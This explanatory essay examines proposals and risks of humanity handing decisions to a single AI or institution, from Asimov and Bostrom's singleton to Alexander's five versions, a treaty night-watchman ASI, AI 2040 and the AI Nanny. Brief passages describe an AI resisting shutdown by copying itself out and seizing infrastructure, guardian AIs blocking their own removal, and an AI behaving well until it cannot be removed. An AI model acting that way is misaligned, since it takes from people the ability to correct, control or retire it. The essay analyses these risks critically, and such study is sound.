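# The risk that humanity hands its decisions to a single AI or institution

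## What it means to hand decisions to AI

Handing decisions to AI means knowingly giving an AI final authority over society's direction. Most warnings about advanced AI concern machines seizing power that nobody meant to give them. On a rival view, the greater danger is that people will give authority over the world's decisions to one AI, or to one institution that runs on AI, because they think it wise or safe, or because they see no way to avoid it.

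In a takeover, the familiar scenario, AI systems gain power over humanity against people's will. An AI attempting this might copy itself onto outside computers, lock out its engineers and seize a power grid to prevent a shutdown. In a handover, people consent to give AI power. A parliament might pass a law that makes an AI's rulings on taxes and war final, with no court or later vote able to overturn them. In drift, authority passes to AI through many small choices, without anyone deciding to give it up. Ministries, banks and hospitals might each adopt AI advisers because the advice is good, and their staff might stop checking it. Twenty years later, none of their staff could do the work without AI.

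Handing over power and having it seized can overlap. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power, but one of the claims listed in support of that scenario is that humans will voluntarily hand such systems substantial power. An AI that already runs the armed forces has less power left to seize. Bales also mentions a route in which a group of people uses AI to seize power from everyone else, and in that case the AI does exactly what its owners want.

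Handoverism is the view that humanity will or should hand over its decisions. Some people predict a handover without endorsing it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an anonymous AI developer who said that rule by AI was not a preferred outcome, but that no other option would remain once superintelligence existed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a lecture audience that people in the industry agree on control by AI because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" more narrowly, for the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI.

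Handoverism also differs from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits the distinction to the essayist Scott Alexander, who finds handoverism plausible. A handoverist in Alexander's sense still puts human interests first and thinks AIs in positions of control may serve them best.

### The AI and the single centre

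The AI in these scenarios is usually a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every kind of thinking. The expected path to it is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims match what its makers, its users or humanity intend. These groups can want different things, so an AI perfectly aligned with one company's owners might serve everyone else badly.

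An unfriendly AI is a very capable AI whose aims conflict with human welfare, whether or not it hates anyone or anyone intended the conflict. The usual argument, as Bales sets it out, is that some systems will choose actions because they promote a goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so these systems will tend to seek more of them. Developers also have no reliable way to give an AI goals that include respect for human flourishing. Bales thinks the argument is worth taking seriously but far from decisive, and doubts that AI will seek power insatiably.

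In a handover, people would give their decisions to an AI they believed to be friendly, whereas takeover is a danger from unfriendly AI. Progress in alignment should therefore make takeover less likely, but it could make a handover more tempting.

An AI or institution that is handed the authority to make decisions might become the only authority left. A single centre is one AI, government, company or other body with the final say over the world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls this a "singleton" and defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

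Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A body that states create by treaty would also qualify if it had both powers, but the United Nations has neither. Even a moral code could be a singleton if its followers everywhere enforced it on one another tightly enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. A singleton doesn't have to be uniform or oppressive. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might enforce a few background rules while people hardly noticed it.

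Even a company with the best AI in the world is not a singleton while its rivals can still catch up or challenge it using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too. Surveillance and other security technology might even allow a singleton to suppress every internal challenge indefinitely, creating lock-in, a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change.

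Handing decisions to AI and concentrating power in one place can happen separately. People could give many AIs final authority, each over its own country or field, and a conquering army could concentrate power without any AI. A handover to a single AI is harder to undo than either of these, because no outside power would remain to help people who changed their minds.

### Authority that people can take back

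Delegating a task or decision to an AI differs from handing it over, because whoever delegates keeps the power to take it back, as a client does with a lawyer. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a report on a dispute between AI company leaders, draws a similar line between whether machines should govern people and whether people should let machines do more of their work and analysis. Castro adds that the industry finds these questions increasingly difficult to keep apart, which is unsurprising because governing consists largely of work and analysis.

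The difference between delegating a decision to an AI and handing it over depends less on the type of task than on revocability, meaning whether people could take the authority back in practice. Suppose a city lets an AI dispatch its ambulances. In the first year, human dispatchers sit beside the system and could replace it within minutes. Ten years later the task is the same, but the city has closed the dispatch room, the dispatchers have found other careers, and the hospitals plan their shifts around the software's forecasts. No one has voted to make the arrangement permanent, and the council still has the legal right to switch the system off, but patients would die if it did.

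*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough to meet these conditions, nor is temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control. Humans could meet both conditions even if they remained numerous and prosperous and still held formal authority.

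Sienicki and Sienicki put this into notation. They write human agency at time *t* as H(*t*), a value between 0, for no meaningful influence, and 1, for strong influence. They then take some process F in which AI plays a part, such as decades of growing reliance, and write Q for the probability that people keep their agency, or regain it, given F. The probability of permanent loss is

P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q.

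Nobody has a calibrated scale for H, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimate of Q. The symbols are still useful because they separate a present condition (H) from a forecast (Q). A country that put an AI in charge for one year during an emergency would have a low H that year, but its Q could stay high if the mandate expired automatically and trained officials stood ready to return. A country that only took advice from AI might have a high H today but a low Q if it was closing the schools and offices that trained people to judge that advice.

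To have meaningful agency in this sense, people need working institutions through which they can challenge decisions, change objectives and rewrite the arrangement itself. They do not need to supervise every action or understand every component. A permanent loss of agency is hard to prove. Evidence that a society depends heavily on AI is easy to collect, but it does not show that the society could never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, though by the time that evidence was conclusive, it would be too late to act on it.

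### Power over people and power to do things

An AI can gain a great deal of power without people losing all of theirs. Bales explains this by distinguishing power-over, the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do, from power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Illegitimate power over another party, which Bales calls domination, leaves that party worse off by definition. But someone can gain power-to without making anyone else worse off. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and therefore power-to, while the patients gain years of life in which to pursue their own plans.

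The standard argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, the ability to achieve goals, since resources help with almost any goal. Someone who concludes directly from this that humans must lose power, because one side's gain is the other's loss, has switched to power-over, or control over others. The conclusion could still be true, but it needs further premises about how the AI gets its power and what it does with it.

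Those premises differ in what people stand to lose. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humans lose influence over the shape of civilization. One can occur without another. For example, if AI systems took the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to humans, people could still live well but have no say in nearly everything civilization did.

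Whether an AI would have reason to seek control over people depends largely on the scope of its goals. A system that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, has reason to treat even minor human interference as a threat, while one that must advise on a single share trade within the next minute has no use for control of civilization. It is less clear whether the first system would use force, since paying for human labour might be cheaper than compelling it, particularly if humans could retaliate or ally themselves with rival AIs. An extremely capable AI might have no use for human labour and face no threat from human resistance, so the motive to dominate people may exist only in a middle range of ability. Bales notes that this would not protect people from an AI that sought the resources they live on. Overall, radical disempowerment follows fairly readily from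 strong assumptions about AI, but those assumptions remain speculative.

Bales assumes an AI with no concern for human flourishing. If a handover went as its supporters hope, the AI would care about human flourishing, and the three kinds of loss would occur to very different degrees. People would keep their health, their comforts and much of their freedom in daily life, so there would be little incapacitation. Disenfranchisement would be nearly complete, because people would have agreed to it.

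Philosophers disagree about whether people who handed their decisions to an AI would be under its domination. Bales uses Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their good. Few people would call those players disempowered. Philip Pettit, however, argues that being able to control others is enough for domination, even if no one uses that ability, and Robert Sparrow argues on similar grounds that even a friendly AI would be humanity's master. The basketball players can also quit the team, a protection that people would lose if they handed over their decisions irrevocably.

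### Early versions of the idea

Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict" is an early fictional treatment of handing decisions to AI. Four great computers, the Machines, manage the world economy, and war and famine have ended. The head of the world government notices small errors in production and asks the robot psychologist Susan Calvin to explain them. Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines are gently pushing their political opponents out of positions of influence, because they calculate that humanity would suffer without the Machines. Officials remain free to ignore the Machines' instructions, but the Machines expect some disobedience and adjust for it in advance, so it doesn't affect the outcome. The head of government finds this horrible, while Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, since humanity was always at the mercy of economic forces it did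 not understand.

The best-known statement of drift comes from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. It reached a large audience in 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy. Joy quoted the passage from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which had quoted the manifesto. Kaczynski predicted that people would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to obey. People would not hand over power voluntarily, nor would machines deliberately seize it. He expected that mach
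decisions would bring better results than human ones, that society would grow too complex for people to run, and that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If humans did keep control, he expected a tiny elite to hold it. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning.

The word "handoverism" reached a wider public in autumn 2026. Parekh traces it from Alexander's October essay "Against Against Handover" to Teslo's essay of 11 November, and then to a post by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley five days later. Teslo had also discussed the idea with *The New York Times* by 4 December, when *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected responses to it from people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

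## The forms of central rule that have been proposed

Alexander's "Against Against Handover" offers five versions of a handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. An illustration by Parekh places them in that order on a slider from human control, as it exists today, to God. Other writers' proposals include a guardian AI that would rule for a fixed period and a treaty that would give AI control of nuclear weapons. The designs differ in who would rule, what the ruler would control, whose consent would be needed, and how people could end the arrangement.

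### Alexander's five versions

Most of Alexander's names refer to familiar institutions, which suggests how each version might work. Kemalist AI is named after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic and whose army regarded itself as the guardian of its secular state. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced another to resign in 1971, and elections later resumed each time. Such an AI would leave politicians to govern and step in only when they threatened the constitution. But someone has to decide when such a threat exists. The Turkish army decided for itself, and sixteen months after the 1960 coup, the new regime hanged the prime minister it had removed.

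President Claude, named after Anthropic's family of AI models, suggests an AI at the head of the executive. A president runs the government from day to day, so this AI would have a much wider scope than a guardian. But presidencies also come with elections, fixed terms, courts and impeachment, and an AI that held office under those rules would rule only until voters chose someone else. This protection would work only if human candidates could still do the job and civil servants could still work for them.

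A parliament of angels would be an assembly of benevolent AIs. If several AIs had to agree before anything happened, a flaw in one would matter less, unless the others shared it. Copies of a single model probably would, and different models with similar training data might. Dividing power among AIs also would not by itself return power to people, who could not vote to dissolve a parliament made up only of AIs.

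Night Watchman is named after the night-watchman state, the smallest government that can still protect people from violence and theft. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea. The watchman has few duties, but it has to be stronger than anyone it might need to restrain, so its place next to God on Parekh's slider makes sense.

The form called God has no limit on its scope. In a passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. As *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) summarises it, people would need only to tell such an AI to arrange things as it saw fit. Teslo thinks, with some hesitation, that Alexander favours this version. It may seem less drastic to someone who, like Alexander, thinks of the state as a service provider.

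Teslo doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Alexander's condition is that "we" should be satisfied, without saying who "we" are. A company's researchers could examine a new AI long before the public could, so in practice only a few hundred people might have to be satisfied.

### A night watchman under treaty

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal by an alignment researcher, details how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might operate as a watchman. It assumes that developers have largely solved alignment but the United States and China are racing each other, so the losing side might start a war to avoid defeat. A leading country, or a coalition of leading countries, would build an ASI with the narrow job of keeping the world at peace.

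The watchman would stop invasions, genocides and engineered pandemics, but leave ordinary crimes, such as a single murder, to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia invaded anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. It would have to watch the world closely enough to notice such preparations, which are easy to detect when an army makes them and harder when a terrorist makes them in a laboratory.

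Consent would come from the major powers. They would negotiate a written list of the AI's duties, then inspect its training to confirm that the AI followed the list and had no secret loyalty to one of them. The proposal accepts that China might demand an exception for an invasion of Taiwan. It compares the negotiation to the drafting of the US Constitution, in which the states compromised over the slave trade because they all wanted a union. That compromise protected the trade from a federal ban until 1808, and the people the states enslaved had no part in it. Most of humanity would likewise have no direct part in a treaty between major powers.

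A consensus of the major powers could change the watchman's duties or retire it, but the watchman would block any other attempt to shut it down or alter its aims. Because consensus requires every power to agree, a single one that did well under the watchman could keep it in place against the wishes of all the others. A reader's comment on the essay adds that countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If the watchman abolished war, any talks about leaving the arrangement would depend heavily on what replaced war as the last resort.

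The proposal's author believes that such a limited role would avoid lock-in. But besides guarding against invasions and pandemics, the watchman would also prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence, stop countries from claiming parts of space too early, resist entrenched authoritarian rule, and prevent extortion and other underhand tactics in negotiations between states. Diplomacy nearly always involves some pressure, so an AI charged with preventing unfair pressure would have a reason to examine almost any treaty.

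A panel of people could decide unclear cases, much as courts do today. Or the AI could work out for itself what such a panel would decide, or what a fair bargain between the powers would look like, but it would then be interpreting the limits on its own authority. It would also keep improving itself so that other countries could safely build stronger AI beneath it, and it might pay for this by earning money in the world economy.

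*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes some variants that would make this expansion harder. In one, separate systems would choose an action, check that it fell within the mandate, and carry it out. In another, a Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else, though nobody has said what would happen if the two disagreed about Taiwan. The author sees the watchman as a transition, after which countries might freely form a world government or choose something else.

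### The handover in *AI 2040*

The most detailed account of a handover is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It recommends a plan, called Plan A, but does not predict that governments will adopt it. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project called Plan A the least bad plan it knew of. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarised the plan in a personal capacity in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

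In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies can design or manufacture the chips that advanced AI needs. The two governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They also trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. This should locate about 98.5 per cent of the existing chips, which then go to licensed data centres where each country can audit the other. The project estimates that a government that trained a military AI on the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks it would take only a year or two to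 develop.

In the early 2030s, existing AI companies train new models inside these data centres. Both governments raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the results. The companies publish all their AI research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Other countries join the regime with less than a full vote, and in return they get access to the models, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth.

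In the mid-2030s, the two governments pause AI development at roughly the level of the greatest human experts. The plan relies on confining these systems rather than assuming they are trustworthy. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out over the network, and guards search people entering and leaving for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the confined systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. The confined AIs work on alignment. In the best case, they help to design a new kind of AI that researchers can prove to be aligned, or at least corrigible (willing to accept correction).

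Authority passes to the AIs around 2040, once people are very certain that they are fully aligned. Alexander divides government into a "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons, and a "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions. The AIs get the final say over the sovereignty layer, while the US president and China's leader keep control of the policy layer. If someone attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. The argument for this is that once AI is aligned, the main remaining dangers come from people, who might break the deal, run a secret AI project or start a nuclear war.

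Governments would consent by signing the deal, and voters presumably through their governments. But the scenario also relies on AI forecasters to convince voters and politicians that its policies will work. By 2040, people would have spent years taking advice from AI and living on a dividend from its work, which had reached $1.6 million a person by 2035. They might well agree to a handover under those conditions, but it would be hard to tell how much the AI had influenced their decision.

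Central rule might come from many AIs rather than one ruler. Each country could give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would then settle their conflicts through bargaining that people could not understand. If a group of AIs controlled every nuclear arsenal and had reached a common bargain, it could act much like a single ruler.

Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan describes the cautious decade before superintelligence as reversible. It is much less clear that people could reverse the handover itself. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the AIs, being fully aligned, would continue to let humans run the policy layer. But people would no longer command the weapons to defend their control of policy, so it would depend on the AIs' goodwill. A corrigible AI might offer a way back, but someone would need the right to correct it. A president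 with that right could use it during a coup, which is what the handover is supposed to prevent. The right would have to belong to a wider body, such as a legislature or all the signatories together, and Alexander's account does not name one.

The AIs' role also grows after 2040. They judge when it is safe to build superintelligence, and Alexander would let them take until 2100 if they asked. In the scenario they start soon after the handover, a date Alexander attributes to the needs of the story. The superintelligences then help plan humanity's future among the stars "in consultation with human governments". Being consulted leaves governments in a weaker position than making policy would, although no one in the scenario votes for the change.

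### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed a guardian called an AI Nanny in a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It would hold back the development of superintelligence, either forever or until people understood how to make it go well, while protecting them from other dangerous technologies.

Goertzel wanted the Nanny to be only somewhat more intelligent than people, by a margin he compared to the gap between people and apes. It would have a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, but it would be connected to surveillance systems across the world and control a large force of robots. Bostrom's later proposal for preventing catastrophe also includes worldwide surveillance. Besides preventing dangerous technologies, the Nanny would work to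 end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Those aims would give it reason to intervene in medicine, farming, housing and most of the rest of the economy.

The Nanny would take account of consent in an unusual way, by predicting what people would think, so no one would have to vote. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. That might stop it from doing something almost everyone hated, but it would protect minorities less well, and people who disagreed with a prediction would have to persuade the Nanny that the prediction was wrong. Goertzel did want the Nanny to be open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misinterpreted its goals.

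The Nanny would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so the time limit would not return authority to people. Humanity would have that time to prepare for superintelligence, but it would live under an authority it could not remove, and might end up with less practice at governing itself than it has today.

### A world government that grows out of an AI project

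Each of these designs would need someone to set it up on purpose. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in "AGI and World Government" that the first project to build human-level AI could grow into a world government without any such plan. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.)

A project with human-level AI could put many copies of it to work on recursive self-improvement. If progress then became fast enough, a lead of a few months could become impossible for rivals to close. The project could use its AIs to design weapons, run companies and advise on strategy, until other countries either depended on it or could no longer resist it. A charter written for a research organisation would by then matter far more than its founders expected, because it would in effect be the constitution of the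 world.

A private project tends towards rule by its chief executive because companies already concentrate command at the top. In an ordinary company, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and staff can refuse an order or leave for a competitor. A company that did most of its work with obedient AIs would need few human staff, and its board would struggle to remove someone who controlled the most powerful technology in the world. Companies also have no close equivalent to the elections and constitutional courts that restrain heads of government. A government project would start with more of these checks, though they would mainly protect that government's own citizens.

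The AI Futures Project expects that even if companies in the current race managed to align their AIs, a tiny group, or just one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AIs would present this group with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The project's best guess is that the heads of the leading companies understand this and continue anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as a lesser evil than their rivals.

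A government might take over a company's AI before this could happen. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and argued that US law already allows the government to take over AI companies. Such a takeover would transfer control from the chief executive to a head of government, but control would still be centralised.

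### Which designs people could take back

An AI that served under an ordinary constitution would hold delegated power, even if its duties were broad, as long as voters could replace it and officials could enforce the voters' decision. Appointing a guardian with only one duty could still transfer power permanently if the guardian controlled every weapon that might be used to remove it.

A guardian designed to have limited power would most likely gain unlimited power through its duty to protect itself. A night watchman or an AI Nanny could not do its job if someone shut it down, so both proposals allow the AI to block threats to its position. Almost anything that would let people remove a guardian could look like such a threat, including a rival AI, an independent army or a secret laboratory. A guardian that followed its instructions perfectly could eliminate these one by one, until people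 had no means to enforce their right to retire it.

The table compares the designs. The entries for Alexander's first three versions follow the institutions that their names recall.

| Design | Scope | Number of rulers | Revocability | Source of consent | Delegation or transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Emergencies that threaten the constitution | Human government, with one AI guardian | Depends on who decides that an emergency is over | Existing constitution | Delegation, unless the AI judges its own mandate |
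| President Claude | Executive government | One AI | High while elections and human rivals remain | Voters | Delegation |
| Parliament of Angels | General government | Several AIs | Low if only AIs have votes | Voters, if they choose the members | Either, depending on who can dissolve it |
| Night watchman under treaty | War, mass killing, rival superintelligences and some diplomacy | One AI, or several in some variants | Major powers must all agree | Major powers | Delegation on paper, close to a transfer in practice |
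| God | Everything | One AI | None unless the AI allows it | Whoever is satisfied that it is aligned | Permanent transfer |
| *AI 2040* after the handover | Nuclear weapons and other last-resort powers, then a growing role | Many AIs that bargain with one another | No stated procedure | Governments, and voters with AI advisers | Transfer of force, delegation of the rest |
| AI Nanny | Dangerous technology, health and basic goods | One AI | Ends within 200 years, in favour of another AI | The AI's prediction of majority opinion | Permanent transfer |
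| First AGI project, if private | Whatever its lead allows | Probably one chief executive | Low once no rival can catch up | None from the public | Seizure or drift, with no grant of authority |

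## The argument that better decisions justify handing over

Several of these designs would give an AI powers that people could never take back. One reason to accept that risk is that an AI might make better decisions than any human government. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, describes this reasoning among people at Anthropic. They think it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep control from an AI that had proved better than any human at curing diseases or averting disasters. Their usual example is driverless cars, and they say that if statistics show these are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all.

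Getting from a safer car to an AI government takes six steps:

1. AI drives more safely than people do, as accident records show.
2. When AI does a life-critical task better than people, people should let it do the task.
3. AI will do more and more of these tasks better, from diagnosing cancer to planning for floods.
4. Governing consists of such tasks, so AI will eventually govern better than people.
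5. Whoever governs best should govern, so the AI's decisions should bind everyone, including people who disagree with them. (**Here a task becomes authority over others.**)
6. People who overruled the AI would usually make things worse, so they should give up the power to overrule it.

Someone can accept step 5 and still reject step 6, the only step that turns authority into a handover. For example, a town might let an AI set binding parking rules but keep the right to dismiss it.

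Some evidence supports the claim that human overrides do harm. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, found that managers who often overruled the results of a job test hired workers who left sooner.

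But while everyone can agree on whether a worker has left or a car has crashed, people disagree about how to count a government's mistakes. A voter who wants lower taxes and a voter who wants shorter hospital queues will judge the same budget differently. A country also can't fight the same war a thousand times to find out which strategy works. The evidence for step 4 will therefore be much weaker than for step 1, however good the AI is.

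Driving also involves less authority over other people. A passenger who distrusts driverless cars can take a train. Pedestrians have less choice, since the cars share their streets, but a legislature decides which cars may use those streets and how fast they may go. A ban on human driving would be a real use of authority, which the accident figures might justify, but the legislature would pass the ban and could repeal it.

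### The state as a service provider

Alexander, whose five versions range from a constitutional guardian to a god, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He regards the state as a service provider, and services may be automated. Citizens pay taxes, and officials they have mostly never met run the courts, the sewers and air traffic control. If an AI could do that work better, replacing the officials would resemble a bank replacing its cashiers with machines, and few people think bank customers lost their freedom when that happened.

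But customers and citizens protect themselves in different ways. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that performs badly and complaining in order to change it. A bank's customers can leave, but most citizens can't easily leave their country, so they depend on votes, protests and lawsuits. If a single AI governed the world, there would be nowhere else to go, and after an irrevocable handover, complaints would work only if the AI chose to act on them. Unlike a bank, a state can also imprison people, conscript them and tax people who don't want its services.

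A defender of Alexander's view could answer that ordinary citizens have very little influence to lose. One vote almost never decides a national election, and someone who gave up that vote in return for honest courts and good hospitals might consider it an excellent trade. This is a strong reply for a single voter, but voters acting together can dismiss a government, and that prospect affects how governments behave. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, partly, he argued, because rulers who face elections and a free press have a strong reason to prevent one. A fully aligned AI would not need that pressure, but people would want it if the AI turned out to have the wrong aims.

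### What a one per cent risk costs

Suppose that people get 10 of every 100 important decisions wrong, and that an AI would get only 2 wrong. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI's aims are wrong, in which case people would suffer a permanent loss as bad as *L* ordinary errors.

Over 100 decisions, keeping people in charge costs 10 errors. Handing over costs 2 errors if the AI's aims are right, which has a probability of 0.99, and *L* if they are wrong. The two choices cost the same, on average, when

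0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × *L* = 10.

Solving this gives *L* = (10 − 1.98) ÷ 0.01 = 802, so handing over is better only if the loss does less harm than 802 ordinary errors. The figures are invented, but they show that handing over could still be the worse choice even if the AI had one fifth of the human error rate.

The gamble is worthwhile if the worst outcome is permanent incompetence, but not if the worst outcome is extinction or endless tyranny and ordinary errors are fairly mild. If an AI with the wrong aims got all 100 decisions wrong, *L* would be 100, far below the threshold of 802. The same holds over a longer period, because the threshold grows with the number of decisions and stays at 8.02 ordinary errors for each. Extinction is a much larger loss. If an ordinary error destroys 1 per cent of what is at stake in a decision, extinction, which destroys all of it, is 100 times as bad and far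 above the threshold. But if an ordinary human error destroyed more than about 12.5 per cent of what was at stake, handing over would be worthwhile even at the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that people left in charge will probably start a nuclear war may therefore favour a handover without being especially optimistic about AI.

Revocability changes the result a great deal. Suppose that people who found the AI's aims to be wrong would have a 90 per cent chance of taking their authority back in time, after damage equal to 50 ordinary errors. The equation becomes

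0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × *L*) = 10,

and the break-even loss rises from 802 to 7,570. The table repeats both calculations for other levels of risk.

| Chance that the AI's aims are wrong | Break-even loss if people cannot take authority back | Break-even loss if they have a 90% chance of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 errors | 370 errors |
| 1% | 802 errors | 7,570 errors |
| 0.1% | 8,002 errors | 79,570 errors |

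To keep the handover reversible, a government would have to train officials who could replace the AI, and let them overrule it sometimes, including when it was right. If that raised the AI's error rate from 2 in 100 to 3, the break-even loss at a 1 per cent risk would fall from 7,570 to 6,580. That is still about eight times the figure for an irrevocable handover, so following step 6 of the argument would mean giving up much protection for a small gain in accuracy.

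The example also overstates the AI's advantage because it compares the AI with people who have no AI to help them. If people with good AI advisers got 4 decisions in 100 wrong, an irrevocable handover would prevent about 2 errors instead of 8, and the break-even loss would fall to 202.

The 1 per cent is the least certain number. Accident rates come from millions of separate journeys, and bad driving soon becomes obvious. But the same aims guide all of an AI's decisions, so a million good decisions by one AI are closer to a single observation than to a million. An AI with the wrong aims might also have reason to behave well until nobody could remove it. A long record of good service would therefore be strong evidence of the AI's skill but much weaker evidence of what it would do with unlimited power.

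Some supporters want to settle the AI's aims before any handover. The blog post *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that it is very important to give most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. It also argues that the AIs should be philosophically reflective and that their values should shift as they reflect. There is good reason to want this, because an AI that permanently enforced the moral beliefs of 1700 would have kept slavery. But people would test the AI before its values shifted, and would later live with the decisions of an AI that nobody had tested in that form. If each decade of reflection brought a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous change, the risk over a century would be nearly 10 per cent.

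### Why knowing better does not make anyone the boss

Even if a handover could be expected to bring better results, that would not give the AI a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund makes this objection to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008), summing it up in a question to the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He divides the case for such rule into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than the rest which decisions those are, and their knowledge entitles them to authority over everyone else. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third.

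A nutritionist may know exactly what the family next door should eat, but they would be right to object if she walked into their kitchen and threw out the biscuits, even if they lived longer as a result. The same mistake occurs at step 5 of the argument for AI government, which infers that an AI should have the power to command because its judgement is better. Estlund can accept every claim about the AI's abilities and still reject that step.

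Estlund adds that any justification for political power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Rule by the highly educated fails this test because other people could reasonably suspect that the educated share some bias nobody has yet identified. People would have similar grounds to suspect an AI that a company had trained on data it chose. John Danaher extended the concern to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) and added that people may not understand an algorithm's reasoning well enough to challenge it.

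The quality of decisions still matters on Estlund's account. A coin toss treats everyone equally, yet few people would accept it as a way to choose a government. Estlund thinks that democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, and in a way that people can reasonably accept. A supporter of AI rule could reply that if an AI decided vastly better than democracy, refusing its rule might look like giving up much better decisions for the sake of procedure.

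In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a person or institution normally has authority over someone who would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting its directions than by using their own judgement. A sailor who has reason to avoid a storm, for example, does better by obeying a good harbour master than by studying the clouds. On this view, an AI that reliably helped people to do what they already had reason to do might have authority over them because of its knowledge.

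Raz's theory supports much less than a handover, though. The harbour master has authority over what sailors do in the harbour, but not over whom they marry. His authority also varies from person to person, since an expert sailor may have less reason to obey. And Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would include the choice of a career or a religion. Supporters and opponents of a handover disagree, roughly, about whether to include a nation's choice of its laws.

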